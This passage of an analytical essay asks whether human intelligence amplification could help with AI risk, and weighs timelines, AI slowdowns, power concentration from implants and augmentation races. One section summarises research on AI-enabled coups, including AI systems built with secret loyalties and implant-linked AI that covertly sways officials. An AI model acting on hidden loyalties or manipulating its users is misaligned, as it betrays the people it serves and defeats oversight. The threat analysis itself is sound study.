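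A halt to AI changes this. If capabilities research stopped while alignment work continued, the halt would have to last ten years without HIA, but only 6.7 years if HIA made both fields 1.5 times as fast. HIA could therefore help during a halt even if it favoured neither field, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's insistence on stopping AI first. They would object, however, that the illustration treats alignment as a fixed amount of work that ordinary researchers will eventually finish. If those researchers would never finish, HIA might be worth having even though it brought dangerous AI closer.

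To argue that HIA has time to work, Benson-Tilsen says that AGI may be decades away because researchers may not have found all the essential ideas. This is in tension with his expectation that more intelligent people would be good at finding difficult ideas. HIA would come too late if AGI is close, but it might hasten AGI if only a few brilliant insights are missing. He could reply that a ban would hold, or that people intelligent enough to have those insights would choose not to pursue them.

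### More able but not wiser

Whether they would make that choice depends partly on qualities that an IQ test doesn't measure. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be disastrous without an adult's self-control but mostly harmless with it. In practice, HIA would raise whatever scientists can easily measure, which mostly means IQ. He suspects that alignment depends more than capabilities research does on patience, humility and a willingness to look for flaws in one's own ideas.

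The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised a similar worry in 2008, without focusing on AI. They argued that science keeps making weapons of mass destruction easier to build, so a few malicious people can do more and more harm. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so increase that danger. They saw this as a reason against cognitive enhancement unless people also became morally better, perhaps through drugs or genetic changes, but they thought effective moral enhancement was probably a long way off. They also accepted that cognitive enhancement has benefits and didn't try to settle whether they outweigh the danger.

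Elizabeth Fenton replied in 2010 that moral enhancement might depend on faster science, so holding back cognitive enhancement to avoid its dangers could block moral enhancement too. John Harris argued in 2011 that reasoning and education are the obvious cures for prejudice and false beliefs, and that cognitive enhancement might strengthen both. This argument works better for some failings than for others, since better reasoning could correct a false belief about another group but would do nothing for a person who understood the harm and wanted it anyway. Harris also worried that engineering people to be good would take away their freedom to do wrong.

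Persson and Savulescu start from nearly the same premise as Benson-Tilsen, that causing harm is easier than doing good, but reach the opposite conclusion. Benson-Tilsen infers that people trying to do good need extra intelligence more, while Persson and Savulescu infer that it would let more people cause a catastrophe. Which inference is right depends on whether people can already cause the harm. More intelligence adds little to the danger of a weapon that anyone can already make, but it could add a great deal to the danger of one that still requires a discovery.

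AI risk also doesn't require malice. Nearly everyone building AI hopes it will go well, so making them kinder might matter less than making them better at judging danger. Even so, one reader of *New cause area* suggested offering free cognitive enhancement to people who also agreed to a moral upgrade, but acknowledged that it would be hard to decide who gets to define moral improvement.

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argued that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, meaning the ability to recognise what matters most and act on it. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and said that almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are not trying to reduce AI risk. The commenter added that they might never have thought about it ten years ago, but that this excuse is much weaker now.

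Another reader objected that the figure was based on a worldwide average IQ of 100. The commenter recalculated with other assumptions and got estimates from one million to 7.5 million. The data on national averages are poor, but even the lowest estimate far exceeds the number of people working on AI risk.

The comparison still leaves out how often everyone else works on the problem. Suppose, for example, that 3,000 people worldwide work on AI safety and 500 of them are among a million people with IQs above 145. That would be one in 2,000 of the most intelligent, against roughly one in three million of everyone else. Very intelligent people would then be far more likely than others to work in the field, though very few would. The same is probably true of capabilities research, so it would be more useful to know how very intelligent people divide between the two fields, but nobody in the exchange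 had that figure.

Benson-Tilsen said he was still thinking about this question. He expects to conclude that HIA remains very valuable, but that it also matters a lot to influence other traits, for instance through good parenting, and to raise these children in a healthy intellectual culture. In the *FAQ* he adds that if enough people use HIA, some of the children should also be wise and persistent. By the same reasoning, others would be both brilliant and reckless.

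The first users might not be typical either. If most people thought HIA was risky or wrong, the parents who went ahead would tend to be overconfident or fond of breaking rules, and might pass those attitudes on. Hostility from everyone else could make the children even more reckless. Making HIA ordinary and widely available would reduce this problem, but only after the first generation.

### Would the children grow up in time?

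Benson-Tilsen's preferred method is reprogenetics, which lets parents make genetic choices for a future child. Geneticists compare large numbers of people to find variants associated with slightly higher intelligence. Each variant has a very small effect, so a large gain requires combining many of them in one embryo. Labs might grow eggs or sperm from stem cells and use repeated rounds of selection or gene editing to combine the variants. That would require further advances in stem-cell biology.

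One estimate in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that the technology could be ready in five to ten years with perhaps $200 million to $1 billion of funding. Benson-Tilsen then allows 15 to 20 years for the children to grow up, noting that von Neumann was making important contributions to mathematics at about 20. A critic commenting on *New cause area* allows 20 to 25 years before an enhanced child could be an active researcher. Together, these estimates imply that the first enhanced researchers would start work in 20 to 35 years, between about 2046 and 2061.

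Even that could be optimistic. Another reader guessed 50 years, reasoning that one lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood in good health before anyone tried larger changes. The reader admitted they had barely looked into it, but the safety concern is reasonable. Benson-Tilsen thinks reprogenetics probably doesn't need testing from start to finish, because billions of living people already provide data on genes and intelligence. A commenter on the *FAQ* replied that the evidence covers small effects, which might not simply add up when a lab combines hundreds of them, and that side effects could take decades to appear.

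Another reason for caution is that a large gain in intelligence may come with some disadvantage. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes "Algernon's law", the idea that if evolution could easily have made people more intelligent without drawbacks, it probably would have. The law has exceptions, because a lab can select much more strongly than nature did and people now have resources that were unavailable during human evolution.

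Yudkowsky said in 2023 that he didn't expect genetically engineered people to arrive in time, though he didn't rule it out. Benson-Tilsen agrees that reprogenetics would be "almost totally useless" against AGI that arrived within 15 years, but he thinks nobody should be confident that AGI will arrive that soon. He argues that today's systems get most of their abilities by copying what people have already worked out, and that they are still much worse than people at learning from few examples and forming good new concepts.

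That reply looks weaker than it would have a year or two ago. One reader pointed out that the best models already produce strong technical results, and METR's finding that AI is helping to speed up AI development also suggests a shorter wait. Benson-Tilsen answers that coding isn't the bottleneck in the research that matters most.

He also calculates what HIA would be worth if AGI might come soon. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that AGI arrives and kills everyone, and that HIA eventually makes the world safe. Getting to safety in year 40 instead of year 50 prevents every catastrophe that would have happened in between. With an annual chance *p*, the reduction in total risk is

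(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

He works this out for annual chances of 5 and 10 percent. The first and last rows of the table extend his calculation.

| Chance of AGI each year | Chance that it hasn't come by year 40 | Risk avoided by being ready ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 8 percentage points |
| 5% | 13% | 5 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1 |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.01 |

One percentage point is a lot when the alternative is extinction, so HIA could be worth funding even for someone who thinks AGI will probably come first. But the benefit almost disappears if the annual chance of AGI is 20 percent. The formula also assumes that HIA will definitely work by year 50 and won't make AGI more likely in the meantime, which is the point in dispute. The calculated benefit is largest when something other than HIA is delaying AGI.

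Making adults more intelligent would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project to do this if it were on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a project, he expects adult methods to take decades too. Nobody knows which change to an adult brain would make it much more intelligent, and there is no large body of data to learn from. Each experiment could take months or years. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's, and it is much harder to get drugs or new cells into them than into an embryo.

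Reducing lead poisoning is one way to raise average intelligence now. A commenter under *New cause area* claimed that a charity working on it can raise people's IQs for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen thought this would be fantastic if true, but he wants many more people at the very top of the intelligence range because he thinks humanity is short of ideas. Another commenter thought the world was shorter of people able to put existing ideas into practice, in which case a higher average would do more good. For alignment, Benson-Tilsen is probably right, since nobody has a finished solution to put into practice. Children protected from lead would also have to grow up before they could help.

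### Anthropic's six weeks

Any version of this plan that starts now therefore requires holding AI back for about 20 years, and quite possibly longer. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the delay would continue if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January.

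Twenty years is more than 170 times as long as six weeks, and the real gap is much wider because Anthropic is delaying one training run, not its research. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

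Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent of Lifland's work, but neither analysis finds a delay close to a decade.

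Amodei thinks slowing AI by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that today's researchers can use the time well. His aim isn't to make time for HIA, and if he is right, the world doesn't need to wait for a more intelligent generation. Lifland disagrees and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He says this would probably require an international agreement, since the United States isn't that far ahead of China.

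Such an agreement could make HIA much more useful. Benson-Tilsen says in the *FAQ* that the purpose of a pause is to allow time to find a lasting solution. He reasons that if HIA is that solution, having it ready a year earlier is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. He therefore wants to start work on HIA now, even though he considers a pause, slowdown or ban on AGI the top priority.

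But it would be hard to keep AI development stopped for the decades he needs. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its chips, heat and electricity use. However, as *HIA and X-risk part 2* explains, people can look for new approaches to AI with ordinary computers and conversation, and it is hard even to define which research a ban should cover. This research could continue during a halt, so dangerous AI might be much easier to build by the time the first enhanced children were old enough to help.

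## Could augmentation concentrate power in those who get it or own it first?

Benson-Tilsen defends HIA on the assumption that anyone who wants it can have it. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* he says a scheme limited to morally good people would probably be unworkable, and would give everyone else a fair reason to fight it. But he expects equal access only after an expensive period of development, so some people would still get HIA years before others. Brain implants add another problem because their maker may still control them after the operation.

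Augmentation could concentrate power in three ways. People augmented early could use their extra ability to gain wealth and influence. A company could control the implant, its updates and the AI behind it, in which case its users might not gain much power. Or augmented people could become a close-knit group that trusts its own judgement too much and that outsiders can't check. A remedy for one of these problems may make another worse. For example, cheap implants for everyone would shrink the early users' lead but give the manufacturer power over far more people.

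### What a head start is worth

In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) call a good positional if its value depends on other people lacking it. If augmentation gave only positional advantages, everyone would pay for it and be no better off. They argue that most mental abilities are not positional, because a good memory is worth having even if all your neighbours have one. An augmented person who solves a problem for society also helps people who were never augmented.

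That conclusion depends on what people do with their ability. A researcher who finds a cure leaves others better off, but someone who outwits a rival for control of a company or a government mostly gains what the rival loses. So augmentation could benefit nearly everyone overall and still shift power towards the people who had it first.

How far power shifts toward early users depends partly on how long everyone else waits for the technology. Suppose, for illustration, that both groups start with the same wealth per person, and that augmentation increases the ratio of early users' wealth to others' by 10 percent a year. After *n* years the ratio is 1.1ⁿ. An early user would be 1.33 times as rich as a latecomer if the others got the technology after three years, and 2.59 times as rich if they got it after ten.

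Equal access stops the gap from growing but doesn't close it. What happens next depends on who grows faster from then on.

| Wealth of an early user compared with a latecomer | 3-year lag | 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| When the others get access | 1.33 | 2.59 |
| Ten years later, if both grow equally fast | 1.33 | 2.59 |
| Ten years later, if latecomers gain 5 percent a year | 0.82 | 1.59 |
| Ten years later, if early users still gain 2 percent a year | 1.62 | 3.16 |

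Early users might stay ahead because they can afford each new model, though latecomers might catch up because they get a better version or because governments tax the early fortunes. An advantage in performance alone, such as finishing a task faster, would disappear as soon as others could match it. The gap lasts when early users have turned their advantage into something that outlives it, such as shares in a company, a political office or a law that favours them.

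Even the ten-year lag gives early users less power than the ratio suggests. If they are 1 percent of the population and start with 1 percent of the wealth, they hold only about 2.6 percent after ten years and would need 48 years to hold half. But if they start with 30 percent, they hold 53 percent after ten years. On these numbers, how wealthy the first users already are matters more than how long everyone else has to wait.

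The philosopher Robert Sparrow has nearly the opposite worry, that early users would soon fall behind. *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) imagines augmentation improving as fast as consumer electronics, so that the best available version looks clunky within five years. People could replace a drug or a wearable device, but parents get only one chance to choose an embryo. Neural implants might work well only if surgeons put them in while the brain is young, as with cochlear implants for children born deaf. In adults, the first operation might leave scars that rule out a second.

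People now spend 20 or 30 years at their peak relative to others. In Sparrow's scenario, that period could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. The first users would then be less likely to stay on top through ability alone, but they would have a strong reason to turn their brief lead into a permanent advantage. Sparrow expects them to work furiously during those years to prepare for the decline.

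Sparrow notes that the price of any particular feature in electronics usually falls, while the price of the newest model stays roughly the same. If augmentation follows that pattern and the devices are replaceable, the lasting elite would be the people who can afford to keep upgrading, whether or not they were among the first users. But his argument depends on rapid progress. If new generations of implants came only every few decades, people would be overtaken at about the rate they are now.

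### Equal rights between unequal people

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama fears that differences in ability could lead to unequal rights. In *Transhumanism* (2004), he argues that political equality rests on a belief that all people share a human essence, which matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. Enhancement is meant to change that essence, so he asks what rights enhanced people would claim and what would be left for everyone else. He adds that countries accepted only after a long and painful process that everyone is entitled to equality simply for being human, and that people in the poorest countries would probably not have access to the technology.

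In *Transhumanism*, a reply to Fukuyama that reuses his title, Bostrom argues that equality under the law has never required people to be equal in ability. A brilliant physicist gets one vote, like everyone else, and the law could treat an augmented physicist the same way.

This seems right about what the law could say, but whether augmented people would keep obeying such a law depends on what keeps equal rights in place. If a widely shared moral principle is enough, a difference in intelligence needn't threaten those rights. But excluded groups also won their rights by organising, refusing to work and making themselves hard to ignore. Those methods would be much weaker if augmented people no longer needed anyone else's labour or consent. Fukuyama could make this argument without the idea of a human essence, and it would be stronger.

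Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who once defended letting parents enhance their children, later distinguished moderate enhancement, which keeps people within the limits of what humans can do without it, from radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond those limits. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, describes Agar's fear that radically enhanced people would stand to ordinary people roughly as humans stand to chimpanzees, so that neither side could deal with the other as an equal. People who expected to live very long lives might even have reason to use ordinary people in medical experiments.

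Agar's conclusion depends on a gap that large and on his rule that supporters of a risky technology must show they can avoid the worst outcomes. The gains Benson-Tilsen discusses would make an average person about as intelligent as some people alive today, and those people have not enslaved anyone. Giving a genius the same gains would come closer to what Agar fears. Small steps could also add up, and *Weak transhumanism* defends moderate enhancement as a path to radical enhancement.

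In a later paper, *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2013) makes a more abstract argument. He thinks enhancement could produce "post-persons", whose interests would count for more than an ordinary person's. It might then be morally acceptable to sacrifice ordinary people for them, so he concludes that nobody should risk creating them. The philosopher Allen Buchanan disagrees that their interests would count for more. He treats being a person as a threshold, so everyone who crosses it has the same moral status, however far above it they are.

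In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Thomas Douglas (2012) accepts that post-persons are possible but doubts that creating them would be wrong. Agar predicts that post-persons would make ordinary people worse off, as humans have made monkeys worse off. Douglas replies that humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would always act morally. Post-persons might owe ordinary people compensation and provide it. Even if they didn't, the value of their own lives might outweigh the harm.

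For anyone worried about power, the weak point is Agar's assumption that augmented people would behave well, because it excludes the most likely danger. Augmented people could dominate others without having a higher moral status, as long as they were strong enough and either believed they had that status or didn't care whether they did.

Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, also allows an exception, accepting having posthuman children if nothing else would prevent an apocalypse. Some advocates of HIA believe something close to that about AI. Agar could accept their conclusion if they persuaded him that no safer method would work.

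### How soon would everyone else catch up?

Buchanan is the most hopeful of these philosophers about access. The Dish's *Enhancing The World* (2012) quotes him saying that the only literate person on Earth would have some advantages, but would live in a much poorer world than one with billions of readers. Computers are also more useful because hundreds of millions of other people have them. Buchanan argues elsewhere that enhancements that make people more productive are the most likely to attract money and spread. Governments would then have a reason to promote them, as they promote education.

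His argument depends on the owners gaining more by sharing the technology than by keeping it to themselves. That is probably true of a company with implants to sell and of a government that wants a larger economy, but it would be false for a small group that wanted to outmanoeuvre everyone else. The argument is also mainly about prosperity, and a country can become richer while a few people take control of it.

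In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, Buchanan, Cole and Keohane warn that powerful inventions create opportunities for domination and exclusion when only some people can get them. They don't assume that markets will solve this problem, and they propose a new international institution to help such inventions spread. Such an institution might, for instance, get other manufacturers permission to make a patented implant, but it would have a harder time finding the surgeons to implant it.

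The history of other technologies suggests long delays are normal. A chart in Bryan (2024), in *Diffusion*, shows that farmers in different American states adopted hybrid corn, which yielded more than ordinary corn, at different times over the three decades from 1930. The economist Zvi Griliches found in 1957 that seed companies had gone first to the areas where they could make the most money. Mobile phones, Urban's precedent, took up to 34 years to reach more than half of humanity. In the illustration above, a 34-year lag would make an early user about 26 times as rich as a latecomer.

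Some gaps last even longer. Brookings' *The study of the distributional outcomes of innovation* gives the example of recombinant insulin, which is made by genetically modified microbes. US regulators first approved it in 1982, but some patients still can't afford it, and minority groups are less likely to have health insurance that covers it.

These are only a few cases, and none closely matches a brain interface. A headset that worked without surgery might spread as phones did. An implant is more like insulin because it requires a health system that can provide surgery and years of care. After more than two decades of human trials, only about two hundred people have one.

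Cheap access might not make the results equal either. The Hastings Center's *Cognition Enhancement and Technological Unemployment* proposes testing the idea on information technology, which has made workers much more productive. Almost anyone in a rich country can now buy a computer, but owning one does little to protect a person whose job a computer can do. Bostrom and Sandberg mention the more hopeful possibility that enhancement does more for people who start with lower ability, because those at the top are already close to what their brains can manage. A few drug studies tentatively support this, but nobody knows whether it would hold for implants.

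Governments could counter this by paying for everyone's augmentation. Sparrow thinks people badly underestimate the cost, because the whole population would need new versions every few years to stay near the best. In a country of 100 million people, replacing everyone's implant every five years would take about 55,000 operations a day. Software updates or wearable devices would be far cheaper, so it is much more realistic for governments to provide those to everyone.

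Supporters of wide access can reply that the majority doesn't need the newest version because it outnumbers the people who have it. Even modestly augmented citizens might be better at noticing, investigating and organising against corruption. The wealth illustration supports this up to a point, since 1 percent of the population with a ten-year lead still has very little of the total wealth if it began with an ordinary share.

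The reply works well where many people's efforts add up, as in elections and markets. It is less convincing where the best single effort wins, as in a race to break into an enemy's computers. A small group can also move more quickly and secretly than a large majority, which has to agree on what to do.

### Who controls the AI half?

Musk hopes that merging with AI will disperse power, which assumes that the AI is part of its user. One way to test that assumption is to ask who could switch the AI off, raise its price or change how it behaves.

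According to Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*, Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, expects healthy users of its implants to address the latest AI model "at the speed of thought" and hear its answers through their earphones. An AI company would normally run such a model on its own computers, so it could suspend a user's account at any time, leaving that person with an implant but without access to the model.

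The implant's maker could also abandon it. Second Sight, a company that made bionic eyes, fitted more than 350 blind people with implants and then discontinued the product as it ran short of money. Some patients were left with useless devices in their eyes and nobody to repair them. They had no say in the decision, even though Second Sight wasn't trying to control anyone. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that people who depend on an outside supply for their enhancement may be impaired if that supply stops.

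Price is a problem for similar reasons. Someone who dislikes an assistant on their phone can download another, but changing an implant requires surgery and, if Sparrow is right about scarring, may be impossible. A company could therefore charge little for the operation and a lot afterwards. Competition would help if every implant worked with several companies' AIs, because users could then switch AIs without replacing the implant.

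The power to alter the AI matters most. A very hostile opinion piece in Current Affairs reports that Neuralink remotely delivered its software fix for Arbaugh's loose threads. The update plainly helped him, but it also shows that a company can change how an implant works without the user visiting a hospital. An update to the AI coupled to the implant could go further and change, in a single day, the advice that millions of people receive about an election.

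If billions of people merged with AIs from three companies, abilities would be widely spread, but those companies could change or withdraw them. Musk's world full of Supermen would not be much of a check on tyranny if one firm supplied everyone's powers. Musk himself controls both Neuralink and an AI business, so a customer could end up getting both the implant and the AI from him.

Much of this is already true of AI on a phone. An implant makes it worse because it is harder to give up, and because a user who relies on it all day has fewer chances to notice that the advice has changed. Engineers could reduce the danger by including an off switch that the maker can't override, and legislators could require companies to keep supporting devices they have put in people's heads. Users could also run an AI on their own hardware, which would come closest to what Musk describes. But that AI would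 probably be weaker than the ones in large data centres, and people who merged to keep up would be tempted to go back to the companies.

### A close-knit first generation

People born through HIA would have no implant for a company to update, but they might still become a faction. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen imagines a large early group who benefit a lot and form a fairly cohesive community. Because they influenced one another's views, they would tend to make the same mistakes. If they presented a united view, they would also be less likely to catch each other's errors. Both they and other people might trust their judgment too much. They could then persuade everyone to let them build AGI when they were wrong about its safety.

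Benson-Tilsen adds that society would be bad at supervising them. Parents, courts and employers have much more practice judging when an ordinary person is lying or overconfident than judging people more intelligent than anyone they have met. Penalties might not work well on such people either. He doesn't say how likely he thinks any of this is.

Intelligence alone probably wouldn't make the group cohesive. Very intelligent people already disagree bitterly about AI, and children born to thousands of families in different countries would grow up with different loyalties. A shared upbringing or persecution would bring them closer. A programme that raised or trained them all in one place would therefore be riskier than one that left them scattered, even with the same children.

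This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who would start with a small number of visibly kind adults. Careful selection lowers the chance that a cruel or reckless person gets enhanced, but it also produces a small group who know one another and share a mission. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that today's researchers couldn't recognise a real solution to alignment, nobody outside the group could confirm that its solution worked, and everyone else would have to trust the group's judgement.

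Separate teams in different countries could check each other's work without needing ordinary people to follow every step. That would be slower and involve more people, so it would require a longer halt to AI development. Open access would also help, since augmented people in every profession and political party would have less reason to think of themselves as one group.

### What augmentation adds when AI may be enough

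All of these routes take years, and a small group controlling very advanced AI might not need any of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, lists "human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence" as a danger separate from an AI taking over. An AI that did exactly what its owners wanted would prevent an AI takeover but could make a human takeover easier.

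By the paper's estimates, human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year once AI systems were doing as much research as people, if the trends of early 2025 continued until then. A group gaining 10 percent a year through augmentation would take 34 years to grow 25-fold. Research effort isn't the same as wealth or power, and the trends may not last, but a short lead in AI could plausibly be worth more than a decades-long lead in augmentation.

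*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways that AI could help such a group seize power without relying on soldiers and officials who might refuse. A head of state could replace those people with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to plan the coup, design weapons or break into military computers.

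The plotters in these scenarios don't need implants. Augmentation might help them direct their AI systems, but a somewhat faster or cleverer human would add little to a workforce of millions of AIs.

Augmenting the people around them could matter more. Suppose ministers and generals used implants linked to an AI that secretly served its maker. The AI could influence how they thought about an order before they had discussed it with anyone. If the implants could also alter brain activity, it might dull their alarm. An ordinary AI adviser could do some of this through a screen, but an official could still leave the room and talk to a colleague without the AI listening.

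Augmentation could also help the defenders, by producing more people able to recognise a plot or find a hidden loyalty in a model. But the first researchers born through HIA are at least 20 years away, and no implant has yet made a healthy person better at reasoning, so people who fear an AI-enabled coup in the next few years can't rely on either.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and ensuring that many groups within and between countries keep access to the most advanced AI. It argues that agreements to share power must be made before AI progress speeds up sharply, since whoever is ahead afterwards may have no reason to sign. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to test their systems for secret loyalties and train them to refuse to help with a coup.

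These measures would also make merging safer, because the AI part of a merged person would come from the same companies. But spreading access to the most advanced AI would increase the number of groups that could build the new bioweapons and drone swarms the Forethought paper also warns about. A government that restricted access to prevent this would be choosing who gets the power, and it might choose itself.

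## Would rivals be forced into a race to augment?

A country that thought augmentation was a bad idea might adopt it anyway, for fear that another country would do so first. If the other country reasoned the same way, both would adopt it even though neither wanted to. The same could happen among competing workers, students or armies.

### How two rivals can trap each other

The table below uses invented numbers as an illustration. Rivals A and B each decide whether to augment their people, and a higher number means a better result for that side.

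| | B restrains | B augments |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A augments | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by augmenting and 3 by holding back. If B augments, A gets 2 by augmenting and 1 by holding back. So augmenting is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore augment and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't solve it, since each side would still gain a point by breaking its word.

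The drop from 3 to 2 stands for surgery, side effects and dependence on new devices, which both sides accept for advantages that cancel out. This is accurate if the benefits are positional. But if augmented people also cure diseases and make everyone richer, "both augment" might be worth 4 to each side. Augmenting would still be each side's best choice, but it would also lead to the best result for both, so there would be no dilemma. If Bostrom and Sandberg are right that most mental abilities are useful even when everyone has them, some races to augment would be harmless or even welcome. The numbers include only what the two sides take into account, though. If their augmented scientists made dangerous AI arrive sooner, the payoffs of 4 would leave out the largest harm.

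A smaller change to the original table produces a different kind of race. Suppose augmenting alone is worth only 2.5, because the operation is risky and the advantage modest. Each side now prefers to hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same (3 versus 2.5), but still prefers to augment if it expects its rival to augment (2 versus 1). The outcome depends on what each side believes about the other, so an exaggerated intelligence report could start a race that neither side otherwise had reason to join.

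### Pressure at school and at work

Suppose 1,000 students compete for 100 university places, and a headset adds ten marks to anyone's exam score. If they all wear one, the same 100 get in and all 1,000 have paid for a headset. They would be under pressure to buy one even if nobody ordered them to, because anyone who refuses starts ten marks behind. Augmentation is often less wasteful at work. A nurse who makes fewer mistakes helps patients even if every other nurse improves by the same amount.

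China's National Science and Technology Ethics Commission tried to address this pressure in its *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024). The commission separates restorative interfaces, which replace patients' lost abilities, from augmentative ones for healthy people. It wants strict regulation wherever people compete, including in education and employment. It would allow some research on improving attention, sleep and memory if the benefits are clear, but the guidelines' section on augmentation covers only devices that need no surgery. The guidelines are not binding, so they would give little protection to a worker whose employer ignored them.

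There is little evidence so far of pressure to augment. Fortune (2018) repeated a newspaper report that many workers in China were wearing brain-wave sensors under their caps or helmets. The sensors monitored the workers but did not improve their abilities. Still, the case suggests that employers could put more pressure on workers than ambitious colleagues could, since an employer can make a device mandatory.

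If a working augmentation appeared, the first people to use it might take most of the senior jobs in a profession and then design its entrance exams around what they could do. Latecomers would find it harder to qualify each year. Employers might also keep most of the gain. If a device made every employee a fifth faster, a company could raise everyone's targets by a fifth without raising their pay.

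Legislators could forbid employers to ask workers to augment themselves, and exam supervisors could collect headsets as they now collect phones. But an implant is harder to remove, and few people would bar a student from an exam because of a choice her parents made when she was an embryo. A country with strict rules might also lose business to one without them, which could put pressure on its government to relax them.

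### Armies that fear being left behind

British and German defence planners applied this reasoning to whole countries in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021). They argue that countries may have to augment or "risk surrendering influence, prosperity and security to those who will". They think ethicists and the public should have a voice but should not decide the matter. They also warn that augmentation could cause a new arms race if governments don't start talking early. The study is not official policy in either country. In a blog post, UK Strategic Command (2021) drew a comparison with cyber warfare and suggested that it could be "even more dangerous if we get left behind" in augmentation.

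In the study's foreword, two generals write that potential adversaries are already developing augmentation and won't accept the same ethical and legal limits. This belief can start a race even when the technology offers little benefit. China's later guidelines, which repeatedly call for moderation, are some evidence against the belief. But they are non-binding and about research, so they may have little influence on an army.

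Armies want augmentation partly because machines are producing more information than soldiers can handle, Federico Mantellassi and Edward Madziwa of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research explain in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (2025). Some military thinkers now regard the human as the least efficient part of the system. One of the most likely uses of a brain interface is letting a soldier control uncrewed vehicles, perhaps a swarm, without a joystick. Mantellassi and Madziwa fear an "enhancement race" in which states drop safeguards to get ahead. They also quote experts who find that governments increasingly see developing these technologies themselves as the best protection against them. To a rival, developing them for protection would look much like preparing to attack.

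Such a race could be dangerous even if nobody won it. The British and German planners illustrate the value of human judgement with the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 overrode a warning system that had wrongly reported an American missile attack. But Mantellassi and Madziwa warn that a faster exchange between people and AI could leave less time for human thought. Two armies competing to decide faster might both give up the time to think that Petrov used.

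An army with a large lead might be tempted to use it before the lead disappeared, and a rival who expected this might strike first. But an army would find it hard to turn better soldiers into lasting dominance. Cleverer pilots would not stop a nuclear-armed enemy from retaliating. An enemy could also attack the interfaces, for instance by feeding them false signals, and the planners expect augmentation to become a more attractive target as an army relies on it more.

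The planners also concede that protection against augmented enemies may not require augmentation, which weakens their argument that countries may have to follow rivals that augment. In the first table, a side that holds back while its rival augments gets a payoff of 1. If ordinary defences raised that payoff above 2, augmenting would no longer be its best reply.

### What governments are doing now

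Governments and companies are competing hard over brain interfaces, but mostly over medical devices and the industry that makes them. Seven national bodies issued China's plan for the industry, *Implementation Opinions of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025). By 2027 they want Chinese electrodes, chips and complete devices to reach an advanced international level, with faster adoption in manufacturing, health care and consumer goods. By 2030 they want two or three globally influential companies and a place for China at the front of the field. None of these targets is for a number of augmented workers or soldiers, although healthy people would presumably use the devices made for factories and consumers.

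According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026), Chinese brain-computer interface companies closed at least 17 funding rounds in the first three months of 2026 and raised more than in all of 2025. Officials plan to start a nationwide pilot of China's flagship system in leading hospitals by 2027, with the goal of a "self-reliant" industry (China Daily, *Homegrown BCI system set to expand*, 2026). Medical evidence lags behind the investment, however. China Economic Net's *China's Brain-Computer Interface Ambitions Meet the Test of Reality* (2026) suggests that the industry's hardest task may be proving that patients benefit in the long run.

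*Brain implant rivalry* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a report by a commission that Congress created to study biotechnology and national security. The commission finds that China is overtaking the United States through its push on manufacturing, data and commercialisation. It worries that this could affect American military strength and even the training of future AI models.

Patents give a more mixed picture. In *Plagues, Cyborgs, and Supersoldiers*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Matthews, Lee and colleagues (2024) counted patent applications up to 2022. The United States was three to five years ahead in many categories, but China was catching up quickly in brain interfaces and had taken the lead in wearable electrodes and in the analysis of brain waves recorded from the scalp. The researchers caution that a patent application doesn't show that a technology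 will be adopted or will help an army. The report's more alarming examples, such as an implant that secretly alters the moods of members of Congress, are fictional scenarios.

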